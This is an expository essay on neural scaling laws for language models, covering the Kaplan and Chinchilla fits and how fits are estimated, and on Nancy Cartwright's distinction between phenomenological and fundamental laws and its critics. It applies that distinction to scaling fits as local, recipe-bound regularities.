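# Phenomenological and fundamental laws, and the status of neural scaling fits

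## What does a neural scaling fit say?

A neural scaling fit, usually called a neural scaling law, is an equation that relates a neural network's prediction error to the size of the network, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training. Researchers estimate the equation's constants from experiments on small networks, then use it to forecast how a larger one will perform. The best-known scaling laws are for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These laws matter commercially because a developer can rarely afford to train its largest model more than once. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) counts them among the important tools of frontier model development, where they inform decisions about architecture and how to divide a computing budget.

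### Loss, parameters, tokens and compute

Software splits text into tokens, such as short words, fragments of longer words, and punctuation marks. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that does come next, then slightly adjusts the parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to make that token more probable. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The number of parameters, N, measures the size of the model, and the number of tokens in the training text, D, measures the amount of data.

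Compute, C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimates that transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, take about six operations per parameter per token, roughly two to produce the probabilities and four to work out the adjustment. Hence C ≈ 6ND, and a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a larger model only on less text.

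The loss, L, is the average error of a model's predictions on text outside its training data. For a language model, it is the cross-entropy of the next token, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one tenth the loss would be 2.30. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of 10.8.

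No model can bring the loss to zero, because many sentences can continue in several sensible ways. The part of the loss that no amount of scale would remove is called the irreducible loss, and the rest is the reducible loss.

### Power laws and straight lines

A quantity follows a power law when multiplying some resource by a fixed factor always multiplies the quantity by another fixed factor, wherever one starts. If X is the resource, the simplest version is

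L = A / X^a

where a is the exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls as the resource grows, and A is the coefficient, which sets the level of the curve. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log A − a · log X

and this is the equation of a straight line. On a graph whose two axes are both logarithmic, so that the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100, the line has a slope of −a, and log A fixes its height. The inference also runs the other way. As Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, point out, a constant slope on such a graph over some interval implies a power law over that interval. If there is an irreducible loss, the plotted curve bends and levels off towards it, and the straight line appears only after one subtracts the irreducible loss from every point.

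The exponent a also determines how much more of the resource is needed to reduce the loss. Halving the reducible loss requires multiplying the resource by 2^(1/a), which is a factor of 2 when a is 1, 4 when a is 0.5, and 1,024 when a is 0.1. The exponents for language models are small, so halving their reducible loss requires a large increase in the resource.

### Two fits, 2020 and 2022

Power laws in machine learning are older than the current models. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 papers on scaling, trace them back at least to 2001, when Banko and Brill saw the error on a word-choice task fall as a power of the size of the dataset. The work that made the subject famous was that of Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI. They trained transformers of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, from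 web pages to which users of the site Reddit had linked. Where data was plentiful and only the size of the model limited performance, they found

L = (N_c / N)^0.076

and where the model was large and only the data limited performance,

L = (D_c / D)^0.095

A third equation, for compute that the developer divides optimally between model size and data, has an exponent of about 0.050. The constants N_c (about 8.8 × 10^13 parameters) and D_c (about 5.4 × 10^13 tokens) are coefficients. N_c is the size at which the equation for model size would give a loss of exactly 1. Both values depend on how the software splits text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to them.

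Under the first equation, doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, which reduces it by about 5 per cent. The equation gives a loss of 2.43 for a model with 750 million parameters and 2.30 for one with 1.5 billion. Each further doubling reduces the loss by another 5 per cent, so halving it by size alone would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues also joined size and data in a single equation:

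L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^α_D

Here α_N and α_D are the exponents for size and data, which the joint fit put at 0.076 and 0.103. They chose the shape of the equation on three general grounds, including that it should reduce to the one-resource equations when the other resource is unlimited, but acknowledged that its main justification was that it fitted the data well. None of their equations contains an irreducible loss. They expected the curves to flatten somewhere above zero, but saw no flattening in the range they tested.

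The second fit came two years later from DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Their equation is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

E is the irreducible loss, which Hoffmann and colleagues identify with the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text. The term A / N^a is the extra loss from having only N parameters, since even a perfectly trained model of limited size falls short of the ideal predictor. The term B / D^b is the extra loss from training on only D tokens, and so for a limited number of steps. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

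Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to design a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text, and the fit often goes by that name. Putting these numbers into the equation gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

The figure is calculated from the equation, not measured. It corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about one in seven for the right token. The published constants are rounded, and with the more precise values that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024, *Chinchilla Scaling*) recovered from the paper's source files, the equation gives 1.92. In this fit, most of the loss is irreducible, and the shortage of data adds about twice as much loss as the shortage of parameters.

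Developers cared about the equation because it predicted that a smaller model trained on more text could reach a lower loss with about the same compute. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text. The equation gives it a loss of 1.99, slightly worse than that of a model a quarter of its size. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model, Chinchilla, it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

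The exponent for size is 0.076 in the fit by Kaplan and colleagues and 0.34 in the fit by Hoffmann and colleagues. Differences in training account for some of the gap, but the exponents also measure different things. The first applies to the whole loss, and the second only to one term above the irreducible part. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) explains that if a fit leaves out a constant floor, the apparent exponent must lie between zero and the exponent of the part that shrinks. For example, doubling Chinchilla's parameters would cut the size term by 21 per cent but the total loss by less than 1 per cent.

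### How researchers make a fit

Mlodozeniec and Frei divide the work into four stages: designing a recipe, training the models, evaluating them and fitting the equation.

The training recipe is everything that stays the same while scale varies: the architecture, the mixture of data, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and the rules for tuning. Individual settings can still change under fixed tuning rules. The learning rate, which controls how large each adjustment is, usually has to change with model size and training length. Comparing a small model that has a good learning rate with a large model that has a bad one would make scale look less useful than it is, so researchers try several settings at each scale and keep the well-tuned runs. *Skaling* (2026) explains that the measured loss should reflect the scaling behaviour of the architecture and not a poor choice of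 settings.

Next they train the models and record a loss for each. Among the papers in Li and colleagues' survey that report the number of runs, the count ranges from four to several hundred, and most have fewer than 50.

Researchers then choose an equation and estimate its constants. The computer starts from a guess at the constants, calculates the loss that the equation gives for every run, compares it with the measured loss and changes the constants to reduce the mismatch. Hoffmann and colleagues measured the mismatch with the Huber loss, a formula that is unrelated to the language model's loss and limits the influence of outlying runs. This kind of search can get stuck at constants that fit better than nearby values but worse than others farther away, so they repeated it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

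The last step is to extrapolate, which means putting a larger N, D or C into the equation than any in the data. A careful team first tests the equation on runs it left out of the fit. *Predict before you train* (2026) reports such a test on networks for particle physics. For each of 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, the researchers varied the learning rate and the random starting point, and kept the run with the lowest loss. They fitted the equation to these runs, then trained five more models with up to 113 times the largest compute in the fit. All five losses were within 0.7 per cent of the forecast.

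### The form and the fit

The phrase "scaling law" covers two claims of quite different strength. The power-law form is the general claim that reducible loss falls as a power of model size, data or compute, with the constants left unspecified. A scaling fit, such as the Chinchilla equation with its five numbers filled in, describes one family of models under one training recipe. Zhao and Ren add that the fit's exponent holds only over the interval where it was measured.

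In Mlodozeniec and Frei's statistical terms, the form is a parametric family, an infinite set of curves from which fitting picks one. The form alone gives no forecast, since it is compatible with almost any rate of improvement. Forecasts also require the constants, which change from study to study. Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues both used power laws but gave conflicting advice on how to use ten times the compute. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 constants imply that a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text, while Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 results imply that both should grow about equally, by a factor of a little over three. Besiroglu and colleagues later re-estimated the Chinchilla constants from the published plots and got a different set (E = 1.82, a = 0.35, b = 0.37) for the same equation.

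An error in the constants is therefore not necessarily evidence against the form. Even if results from many kinds of network and data support the form, any particular set of constants may still be wrong.

It remains unclear what sort of law either of them is. In a 2024 lecture at MIT, the computer scientist Phillip Isola warned students not to mistake the scaling laws for physical laws derived from first principles, and called them "much more empirical". *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) also classes them as simple empirical laws, and its examples from physics include the laws of Kepler, Boyle, Hooke and Ohm. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that a fitted power law does not by itself identify a mechanism.

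The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright distinguished phenomenological laws, which describe what happens in concrete kinds of situations, from fundamental laws, which are abstract statements that physicists hope will explain the phenomenological ones. She argued that the phenomenological laws are truer. The questions for neural scaling fits are which kind of law they are, how well the evidence supports them, whether they explain anything about the networks they describe, and whether we should believe the theories that researchers now offer to explain them.

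## What separates a phenomenological law from a fundamental one?

Philosophers and physicists use the word "phenomenological" differently. For philosophers, a phenomenological law traditionally concerns things that people can observe, such as the path of a planet, and a theoretical law concerns things that they can only infer, such as electrons. Physicists instead contrast phenomenological laws, which describe, with fundamental laws, which explain. Cartwright (1983), in *How the Laws of Physics Lie*, adopts the physicists' usage. She points out that physicists speak of phenomenological theories of superconductors and of collisions between subatomic particles, which people cannot readily observe.

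Her example is a law about light and magnetism. In 1845 Michael Faraday sent light through a piece of dense glass in a magnetic field and found that the field turned the plane in which the light vibrated. A year later the astronomer George Airy showed that the wave theory of light could represent this effect if extra terms were added to its equations. Airy chose the terms because they gave a rotation, and could not explain why a magnet should produce them. Hendrik Lorentz's electron theory provided an explanation about half a century later. Light sets the electrons in the glass oscillating, and a magnetic field exerts a force on moving electrons. Light that vibrates in a single plane is equivalent to two waves that rotate in opposite directions. The force on the electrons makes one wave travel slightly faster than the other, so the plane of vibration turns as the light crosses the glass.

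Lorentz's theory is fundamental because it explains why the plane of polarization turns, while Airy's law is phenomenological because it only describes the turning. Cartwright stresses that this has nothing to do with the electron being unobservable. An equation about electrons would also be phenomenological if it only described what they do.

Many phenomenological laws are quite modest. *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, the third essay in Cartwright's book, mentions Fick's law of 1855,

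J = −D · dc/dx

according to which a dissolved substance flows from high to low concentration at a rate J proportional to the steepness of the difference, dc/dx. The constant D depends on the substances, and experimenters measure it. The essay also quotes a zoology textbook on the knife fish of Central and South America, which hide by day and come out at night. The zoologist's sentence needs an unstated "usually", but with that word added it is true. Most readers would expect the great laws of physics to do better than this. Cartwright argues that they do worse.

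### One charged body and two laws

Her target is the view that laws of nature describe facts, which she calls the facticity view. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between two bodies of mass m and m′ at a distance r,

F = G · m · m′ / r²

and Coulomb's law gives the force between two charges q and q′ by an equation of the same shape,

F = k · q · q′ / r²

where G and k are constants of nature. An electron and a proton have both mass and charge. The electric attraction between them is about 10^39 times stronger than the gravitational one, so the law of gravitation, as a description of the force between them, is wrong by that factor. Coulomb's law comes extremely close in this case, but it leaves gravity out, so it is not exactly right either. In general, every pair of charged bodies is a counterexample to the law of gravitation, and every pair of bodies with mass is a counterexample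 to Coulomb's law.

One can repair the law of gravitation by adding a condition: if no other forces are at work, the force between two bodies is G · m · m′ / r². Cartwright accepts that this version is true. But it no longer applies to charged bodies, and one of the law's chief uses is to help explain what happens when several forces act together. To explain the motion of a charged body, a physicist works out what gravity and the electric force would each do alone, then combines the results. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill called this the composition of causes. It works only if each law keeps the same form in combination as it has alone. But the effect gravity would have alone is not the effect that occurs when both forces act. The law would have to give the actual effect to be true of the combined case, but it has to give the effect of gravity alone to help explain that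 case. Much of the book rests on this trade-off between truth and explanatory power.

It is easy to write a single law for the combined effect of gravity and electricity on bodies with both mass and charge, and Cartwright grants that such "super laws" are sometimes available. But she has three objections to them. Scientists can explain many complicated situations for which nobody has a super law. Those that exist may explain very little, just as "because they all do" is a poor answer to someone who asks why the quail in the garden bobs its head as it walks. And even a good super law leaves out how the separate causes bring about the result.

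Physics students learn instead that each law gives a component force, and that vector addition combines the components into a total, the resultant force. Both laws would then be true, each of its own component. Cartwright replies that people add forces when they calculate, but "Nature does not 'add' forces." In her view only the resultant exists. Mill had held that a body driven north by one force and east by another moves exactly as far in each direction as the two forces would have carried it separately. Cartwright objects that a body moving steadily northeast never travels due north. A body pulled equally in opposite directions stays where it is, but Mill's account implies that it has moved several feet to the left and several feet to the right.

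She admits that intuitions about these cases differ, so she adds one from atomic physics. Textbooks calculate the energy of a carbon atom in its ground state in three stages. The first averages the repulsion that the inner electrons exert on the two outer ones, and gives a single energy level. The second corrects for the difference between the average and the exact electric interaction, which splits this level into three. The third adds the interaction between the electrons' spin and their orbital motion, which splits the lowest of the three levels into three again, making five. The explanation of the five levels therefore appeals to three levels that the electric interaction produces. But the lowest of those three does not occur in the real atom, and it is not part of any level that does. We can truly say only that the three levels would occur if the electric interaction were the only one.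 Cartwright agrees that this matters to the explanation, but says that no existing account shows how a truth about different circumstances can explain what happens in the actual ones.

### Where measurement corrects the theory

A defender of fundamental laws can concede all this and still hold that phenomenological laws follow from them, given a detailed enough description of the situation. Any mismatch would then come from the approximations physicists make to keep the mathematics manageable. Cartwright argues in her sixth essay that these approximations often bring a poor theoretical result closer to the facts.

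One of her cases is an amplifier, a circuit that uses a transistor to enlarge a small electrical signal. Its gain is the ratio of the output signal to the input. The measured gain is 44, but a calculation from transistor theory gives a value far from that. The engineer then measures the actual device and corrects the calculation, which brings the predicted gain to 47.5, within about 8 per cent of the measured value.

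The corrected equation describes the amplifier tolerably well, but nobody could have derived it from theory alone. This weakens a common argument for the truth of the laws of electricity, because if measurements on a device make a prediction accurate, its accuracy is weak evidence for the theory the calculation started from. The laws may still be true, since the original calculation also relied on a simplified picture of the transistor and the error may lie there.

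Her other case is exponential decay. A sample of N₀ radioactive atoms shrinks with time t as

N = N₀ · e^(−λt)

where λ is a constant for each kind of atom, so the sample halves again and again at equal intervals. Experiments confirm this law very well. Yet nobody can derive it rigorously from quantum mechanics, the fundamental theory of atoms. Strictly applied, the theory implies that the probability of an atom's surviving falls more slowly than an exponential in the first instants and again at very late times. Physicists obtain the exponential by approximation. Cartwright concludes that here too the phenomenological law has the better claim to truth, and that the approximations improve on what the fundamental equation strictly implies.

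This example is weaker than the amplifier. In ordinary radioactive materials, the departures from the exponential law that quantum mechanics predicts are far too small or occur too late to detect, so experiments that confirm the law do not count against quantum mechanics. In 1997 physicists observed a departure at short times in cold sodium atoms escaping from a trap made of laser light. The result agreed with quantum mechanics and showed that the exponential law was an approximation in that experiment.

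### The simulacrum account

Cartwright still has to explain what role fundamental laws play in a successful explanation if they do not describe the world. On the traditional covering-law account, one explains a fact by deducing it from a law and the particular conditions. A law cannot explain a fact in this way if it is false of the thing in question.

Cartwright proposes the simulacrum account instead. A simulacrum has the appearance of a thing without its substance. The physicist first builds a model, a simplified stand-in for the real system, whose imaginary parts obey the fundamental laws exactly. In a model of the amplifier, for example, a few ideal resistors and an ideal source of current may replace the transistor. The physicist then derives from the model an equation for how the system behaves. This equation is a phenomenological law, and it may be true of the real amplifier even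 though that amplifier contains no ideal parts. The fundamental laws are true only of the objects in the model. Cartwright allows that the model may use a theory without being consistent with it.

On this account, evidence from the real system supports the phenomenological law but does not automatically support the theory from which the physicist derived it. Cartwright does not extend these doubts to the things that theories mention. She believes in electrons because claims about what they cause in particular processes are well tested. She told The Philosophers' Magazine that she never meant to attack realism, only the truth of certain very abstract principles. Her view came partly from watching how laser engineers work. In their classes, articles and laboratories, she did not find the usual picture, in which engineers need only find the right abstract description of their materials and can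 then use the laws to work out what happens.

The account does not, however, explain why some models lead to good phenomenological laws and others do not. The natural explanation is that the successful models resemble the real system in the respects that matter. But if a real transistor behaves much like the ideal parts in the model, the laws that hold exactly in the model hold approximately for the transistor. Cartwright needs cases where the laws are not even roughly true of the real system, and for these she relies heavily on the argument about forces.

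### Are component forces real?

Lewis Creary answered that argument in 1981, a year after Cartwright first published the essay. Creary distinguished laws of influence, which give the forces acting in a situation, from laws of action, which give the motion those forces produce together. The law of gravitation and Coulomb's law are laws of influence, and Newton's second law, F = ma, is a law of action. In Creary's view, the gravitational and electric forces are both real and the resultant force is a mathematical fiction. Each force law is then true even of bodies with both mass and charge, because it describes only one of the forces on them.

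Cartwright had done little to rule out real component forces, as Wilson (2009) observes in *The Causal Argument Against Component Forces*. She had rejected only the view that they are real as parts of the resultant, and her examples concerned parts of motions, not parts of forces. In the 1983 version of the essay, Cartwright concedes that Creary "may well be right about resultant and component forces", but she doubts that his scheme works outside mechanics, which is unusual in having one general rule for combining influences. Fick's law, for instance, holds only while differences in concentration are the sole cause of the flow. If the temperature also varies from place to place, it drives an additional flow, called the Soret effect, and physicists add a term to Fick's law to cover it. That term is specific to this situation and does not show them how to combine other influences. A colleague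 in engineering told Cartwright that the available methods of statistical mechanics, the theory that ought to cover such flows, could not treat 90 per cent of engineering systems. She also suspects that in many sciences Creary's influences would be "shadow occurrences", which philosophers postulate to save the laws and which no experiment has found.

Spurrett (2001), in *Cartwright on laws and composition*, replies that a law of influence can be true even if nobody knows how to combine it with others. Spurrett mainly objects to Cartwright's assumption that a law either states what actually happens or is false. A law may instead state a tendency, which can operate without producing its usual result. Aspirin, for example, can have its usual effect on the body and still leave the patient with a headache. Spurrett asks the reader to imagine a charged body that hangs motionless above the ground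 because an electric force exactly balances its weight. If only the resultant force exists, there is no force on the body, and it is hard to explain what is happening or what would happen if the charge changed slightly. If both forces exist, the body stays still because they cancel. Spurrett adds that Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge depended on adding forces in this way, which is awkward for Cartwright because her confidence in electrons rests on experiments of that kind.

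Like Cartwright, Wilson holds that the resultant force exists and the component forces do not, but for a different reason. If the resultant is enough to produce a body's motion, and the components together are also enough, then the motion has two complete causes when it needs only one. Wilson keeps the resultant because Newton's second law seems to refer to a single force and because people generally feel a single force. A rider on a spinning fairground ride, for example, feels one push against the wall, not a separate pull of gravity. Wilson suggests that something other than component forces, such as potential energy, could explain how a body under two balanced influences differs from a body under none.

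But Wilson denies that the laws are therefore false. One can read the law of gravitation as a law about what happens when other influences are negligible. Read this way, it is true, and it still helps to explain the mixed cases, because a further law connects what each influence would do alone with what they do together. This partly answers Cartwright's puzzle about the carbon atom. What would happen under the electric interaction alone is relevant to the real atom because quantum mechanics also contains the rules for adding the effect of spin.

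Philosophers have not settled whether component forces exist. Rowbottom (2016), in *On Component Forces in Physics*, argues on historical and operational grounds that they do. Olivier Massin, in *The Composition of Forces*, holds that both component and resultant forces exist, since a resultant is just those component forces that nothing counteracts. The truth of the laws does not depend on who is right. Creary, who accepts component forces, and Wilson, who rejects them, both find a reading on which the law of gravitation is true and still explanatory. Cartwright's conclusion follows only if a law has to describe the whole outcome, and she later relaxed that demand. Spurrett points out that in *The Dappled World* (1999) she reads the law of gravitation as a statement about the force between two masses, not about how they move. By then she argued that regularities arise only in "nomological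 machines", stable arrangements of parts that produce a regularity when they run undisturbed.

### How far do the laws reach?

The later disagreement is about scope. Cartwright holds that the evidence for the laws of physics supports them only in the kinds of situation that physicists know how to model. She borrows an example from the philosopher Otto Neurath, a banknote that flutters down into a city square. A compact ball dropped in a vacuum obeys Newton's second law, with gravity as the force, but physicists have no good model of what wind does to the banknote. Someone who insists that the second law still holds must assume that the wind exerts whatever force would satisfy the equation, and Cartwright sees no independent evidence for that assumption.

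Hoefer (2008), in *For Fundamentalism*, defends the opposite view, that exact mathematical laws govern all matter at all times and places. Hoefer's main example is the hydrogen atom, for which the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, has an exact solution. The solution gives a stable atom, whereas classical physics predicts that the electron falls into the proton. It also gives a set of permitted energies whose differences match the light that hydrogen emits. Physicists don't have to correct this calculation with measurements, as engineers do for the amplifier. No one can solve the equation exactly for heavier atoms, but Hoefer argues that the patchwork of approximate models used for them reflects the limits of human calculation, not of the law.

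Hoefer adds that the same few kinds of particle make up matter everywhere, so a law that holds for a hydrogen atom in a laboratory instrument probably holds for one in a living room. If we accepted the Schrödinger equation inside a car engine only after someone had modeled the burning fuel in detail, we would be requiring physicists to derive much of chemistry from physics first. We can believe that atoms always obey certain laws without believing that humans can carry out that derivation.

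In her reply, printed after Hoefer's chapter, Cartwright says that a theory holds wherever its concepts can describe everything relevant to the outcome, whether in a laboratory or outside one. Hydrogen atoms in different places are subject to different influences, and she doubts that quantum mechanics can represent all of them. In the interview with The Philosophers' Magazine, she calls it a matter of "how big an induction you want to make". People often use a magnet successfully to get a pin out from between floorboards, though nobody has a model of that particular pin and floor. The success supports the rough claim that magnets attract pins, but in her view the belief that an exact law covers the case goes well beyond that evidence.

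Cartwright concedes that her argument does not show that the laws fail beyond the cases that have been modelled, only that we lack support for believing that they hold there. Hoefer concedes that quantum mechanics and general relativity are not strictly true, so he ends up defending the laws of some future physics. If today's physics were final, he would accept that Cartwright's view is more accurate. Her view therefore holds up fairly well as an account of the equations physicists have now, but Hoefer's point about common ingredients is still a reason to expect a law to extend somewhat further than the cases anyone has modelled.

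### Which conclusions survive?

The claim in her title is too strong. Explanatory laws need not be false, since a law can truly state one influence among several, or what would happen in isolation. Phenomenological laws are also not always truer. Spurrett, following Mill, compares Newton's laws with Kepler's, which describe the planets' orbits as ellipses. The planets depart slightly from perfect ellipses because they attract one another. Newton's law of gravitation accounts for these departures, so it describes the orbits better as well as explaining them. It also applies to comets and cricket balls.

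The distinction between describing and explaining survives, and it does not depend on what scientists can observe or which science they practise. Cartwright writes that some laws of physics state facts and that some laws of biology, particularly the explanatory ones, do not. Nor does any of these critics refute her point that an equation's agreement with measurement supports an underlying theory only to the extent that the theory, and not further measurement, determined the numbers. Spurrett allows that phenomenological laws may be more accurate and useful in most situations, and Hoefer recommends Cartwright's philosophy "wholeheartedly" to engineers and experimentalists.

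Phenomenological laws can fail too. Fick's law fails when the temperature varies, just as the law of gravitation, taken as a description of the total force, fails when the bodies have charge. Cartwright can still call Fick's law true because she takes it to cover only the kind of situation in which experimenters have tested it. Anyone who applies it to a new kind of situation is making a larger induction and needs the same sort of grounds that she demands from believers in fundamental laws.

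## In what sense are scaling fits phenomenological laws?

Applying Cartwright's distinction to neural scaling fits extends her view, since she did not write about them. Her examples suggest three tests for a phenomenological law, though she gives no checklist. A phenomenological law such as Fick's describes what happens in a concrete kind of situation, experimenters can confirm it by setting up that situation and measuring, and it leaves out why things happen that way. The last test holds only in the physicists' usage that she adopts. Siegel and Craver, in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, distinguish several uses of the phrase, and in some of them a phenomenological law does explain.

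How well a scaling law passes these tests depends on how specifically it is stated. The weakest claim is only that the relationship has a power-law form. A stronger claim specifies an equation, such as Chinchilla's, but leaves its constants open, and the strongest also includes their fitted values.

### From the form to the fit

Simon and colleagues state that, for any single family of architectures, the final loss follows a power law in compute, data and network size. This general form covers a huge range of situations without describing any one in particular. No single run can count against it, because some exponent and coefficient will match any one loss. A series of runs can count against it if the reducible loss does not fall along a straight line on logarithmic axes, although researchers who also choose the irreducible loss have some freedom to straighten the line. The form also does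 not explain the pattern, and Simon and colleagues go on to ask why the loss follows a power law at all and what determines the exponent. Its generality therefore does not make it fundamental in Cartwright's sense, because her fundamental laws are supposed to explain.

An equation with free constants commits its users to more. In the equation that Hoffmann and colleagues chose, L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b, doubling the number of parameters changes the loss by

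L(2N, D) − L(N, D) = −(1 − 2^(−a)) · A / N^a

The amount of text, D, does not appear on the right-hand side. For any positive values of A and a, a larger network has a lower loss, and the improvement is the same however much text there is. The joint equation of Kaplan and colleagues also consists of powers, but there the improvement from a larger network depends on D. Researchers can therefore test the shape of an equation before they settle its constants.

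The Chinchilla equation failed one such test. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained networks by repeated passes over the same 200 million tokens. Under a standard recipe, a network with 1.4 billion parameters had a higher loss than one with 600 million. The Chinchilla equation cannot fit this result, because with positive constants its predicted loss always falls as the number of parameters, N, increases. The likely cause of the higher loss is overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training text that do not recur in other text.

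Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, trace this failure to the equation's calibration on plentiful text that the network reads once. They add that D stands for both the tokens a network processes and the distinct tokens available, and these numbers differ once text repeats. The equation also fails when text is very scarce. For half a million tokens, the published constants give a loss of about 12 even for an infinitely large network, while a network that guessed uniformly from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. The equation with free constants thus describes one regime of training, and experiments can find where that regime ends. The equation does not explain its power-law terms. Hoffmann and colleagues motivate these terms with theoretical results on two-layer networks and on training algorithms, but they fitted the exponents to the data.

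A fit for one training recipe passes all three tests. An example is the fit for Delphi, a set of language models from Marin, a project that develops such models in the open. The recipe specifies the architecture, the mixture of text, the optimiser and a rule for changing the learning rate as training gets longer, so that a compute budget determines a complete configuration. According to Marin's *About Delphi*, the team fitted a scaling law to its smaller models and registered a forecast for the largest before training it. That model had 25 billion parameters, read about 600 billion tokens and took 300 times as much compute as the forecast. Its final loss was within 0.2 per cent of the predicted value. The result directly tested a claim about a concrete situation, and the equation does not explain it.

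This accuracy usually holds only within a narrow class of models. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling* (2024) notes that extrapolation typically requires models that share an architecture and a source of text, and differ only in size and amount of training data. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) compares a standard network with one that gains parameters during training, and finds that they have different exponents. To match the growing network at 10^20 operations, the standard one needs 1.6 times as much compute. According to the fits, the ratio is 2.7 at 10^25 operations, roughly the compute used in a modern training run. Applying the standard network's fit to the growing one would therefore produce an error that increases with scale.

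Scaling fits therefore show much the same trade-off between scope and accuracy that Cartwright describes in physics. She argues that the law of gravitation, read as a description of the total force, is false of every charged body. The power-law form need not be false of any network, but only because it doesn't specify the values of its constants. A claim as general as the form and as precise as a fit, such as that doubling the parameters of any language model cuts its loss by 5 per cent, would be false.

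### Kepler's ellipses

Cartwright's idea of nomological machines offers a reason why an accurate regularity should be so local. According to *Nomological machines and the laws they produce*, a chapter of *The Dappled World*, such a machine needs parts with stable capacities that operate repeatedly in a stable arrangement and a suitable environment. She qualifies each condition with "enough" because nothing in the world is perfectly fixed.

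Her main example is Kepler's finding that Mars moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. The machine's parts are the sun and the planet, which the physicist treats as points. The relevant capacity is the sun's gravitational attraction, which pulls the planet inwards. Newton proved that this orbit requires a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and that such a force can produce the ellipse.

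The proof works only if no third body pulls on the planet and nothing else disturbs it, a condition Cartwright calls shielding. In the solar system, the pull of the other planets slightly violates this condition. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus strayed from its calculated path and inferred that an unknown planet, Neptune, was pulling on it. The physicist Richard Feynman took the discovery to show how a correct law leads to new ones. Cartwright instead concludes that astronomers had misdescribed the machine because they believed it was shielded from bodies they had not counted.

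She distinguishes a capacity from the regularity it produces in a particular arrangement. The same gravitational pull produces an ellipse in one arrangement, a falling stone in another and no motion in a third. The solar system is a machine that occurs naturally, but she writes that the arrangements are more often "engineered by us, as in a laboratory experiment".

### A series of training runs as a machine

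Scaling runs belong among the engineered machines, though Cartwright does not make this comparison herself. The arrangement is the training recipe. Li and colleagues list some of the choices it involves, including the shape of the network, the batch size (how much text the network processes before each adjustment) and the learning rate schedule. Model size and amount of text are the machine's adjustable settings, and each training run operates the machine once at one combination of them.

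The capacities are harder to identify. Plausible candidates are the optimiser's capacity to reduce the loss, the network's capacity to represent patterns, and the text's capacity to supply patterns worth learning. Cartwright sets a high standard for capacities in an exact science. Physicists can tell that a body is charged without waiting for it to attract something, and they have an exact formula for the strength of the attraction and rules for combining it with other forces. She contrasts this with her own irritability, which people recognise only when she displays it. A network's capacity to learn is closer to irritability than to charge. Nobody can calculate an architecture's exponent by inspecting it before training, and there is no general rule for combining an optimiser's contribution with a dataset's.

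There are some signs of stable contributions. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, the growing network improved the exponent by a similar amount on two sets of web text, one of which was a version of the other filtered for educational content. We would expect a capacity's effect to carry over like this from one arrangement to another. But two closely related datasets are weak evidence, and the result gives no formula for the effect.

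This limits how far the idea of a machine applies here. Cartwright's boldest claim is that a machine lies behind every highly reliable regularity that people feel they understand. Scaling curves may be reliable, but few researchers would say they understand them. Cartwright does, however, allow for machines whose behaviour nobody can rigorously derive from a theory. A series of training runs fits that looser description, because its arrangement is well specified but its capacities are poorly known.

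Shielding takes the most work, and Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They fitted scaling laws to networks with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the forecasts on networks with up to 268 million. At each scale they tried different combinations of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. With 4 combinations per scale, no law was visible. With 16, the poorly tuned runs still added too much noise for a reliable estimate. The curve appeared with 64 combinations but extrapolated badly, and it became accurate only with 256.

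Other choices mattered much less. Six ways of counting a network's parameters all gave reasonable curves. Lowering the learning rate during training cut the forecast error by 98 per cent, but the law was still recognisable without it.

Numerical instability and programming errors can disturb a scaling fit, just as badly chosen hyperparameters can. For example, a programming error can leak information about the token that the network has to predict. A small network may be unable to exploit the leak, so the error may show up only at larger sizes. The disturbances in Kaplan and colleagues' recipe took years to identify. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) attributes the difference between their advice and Chinchilla's to three technical details, including optimiser tuning.

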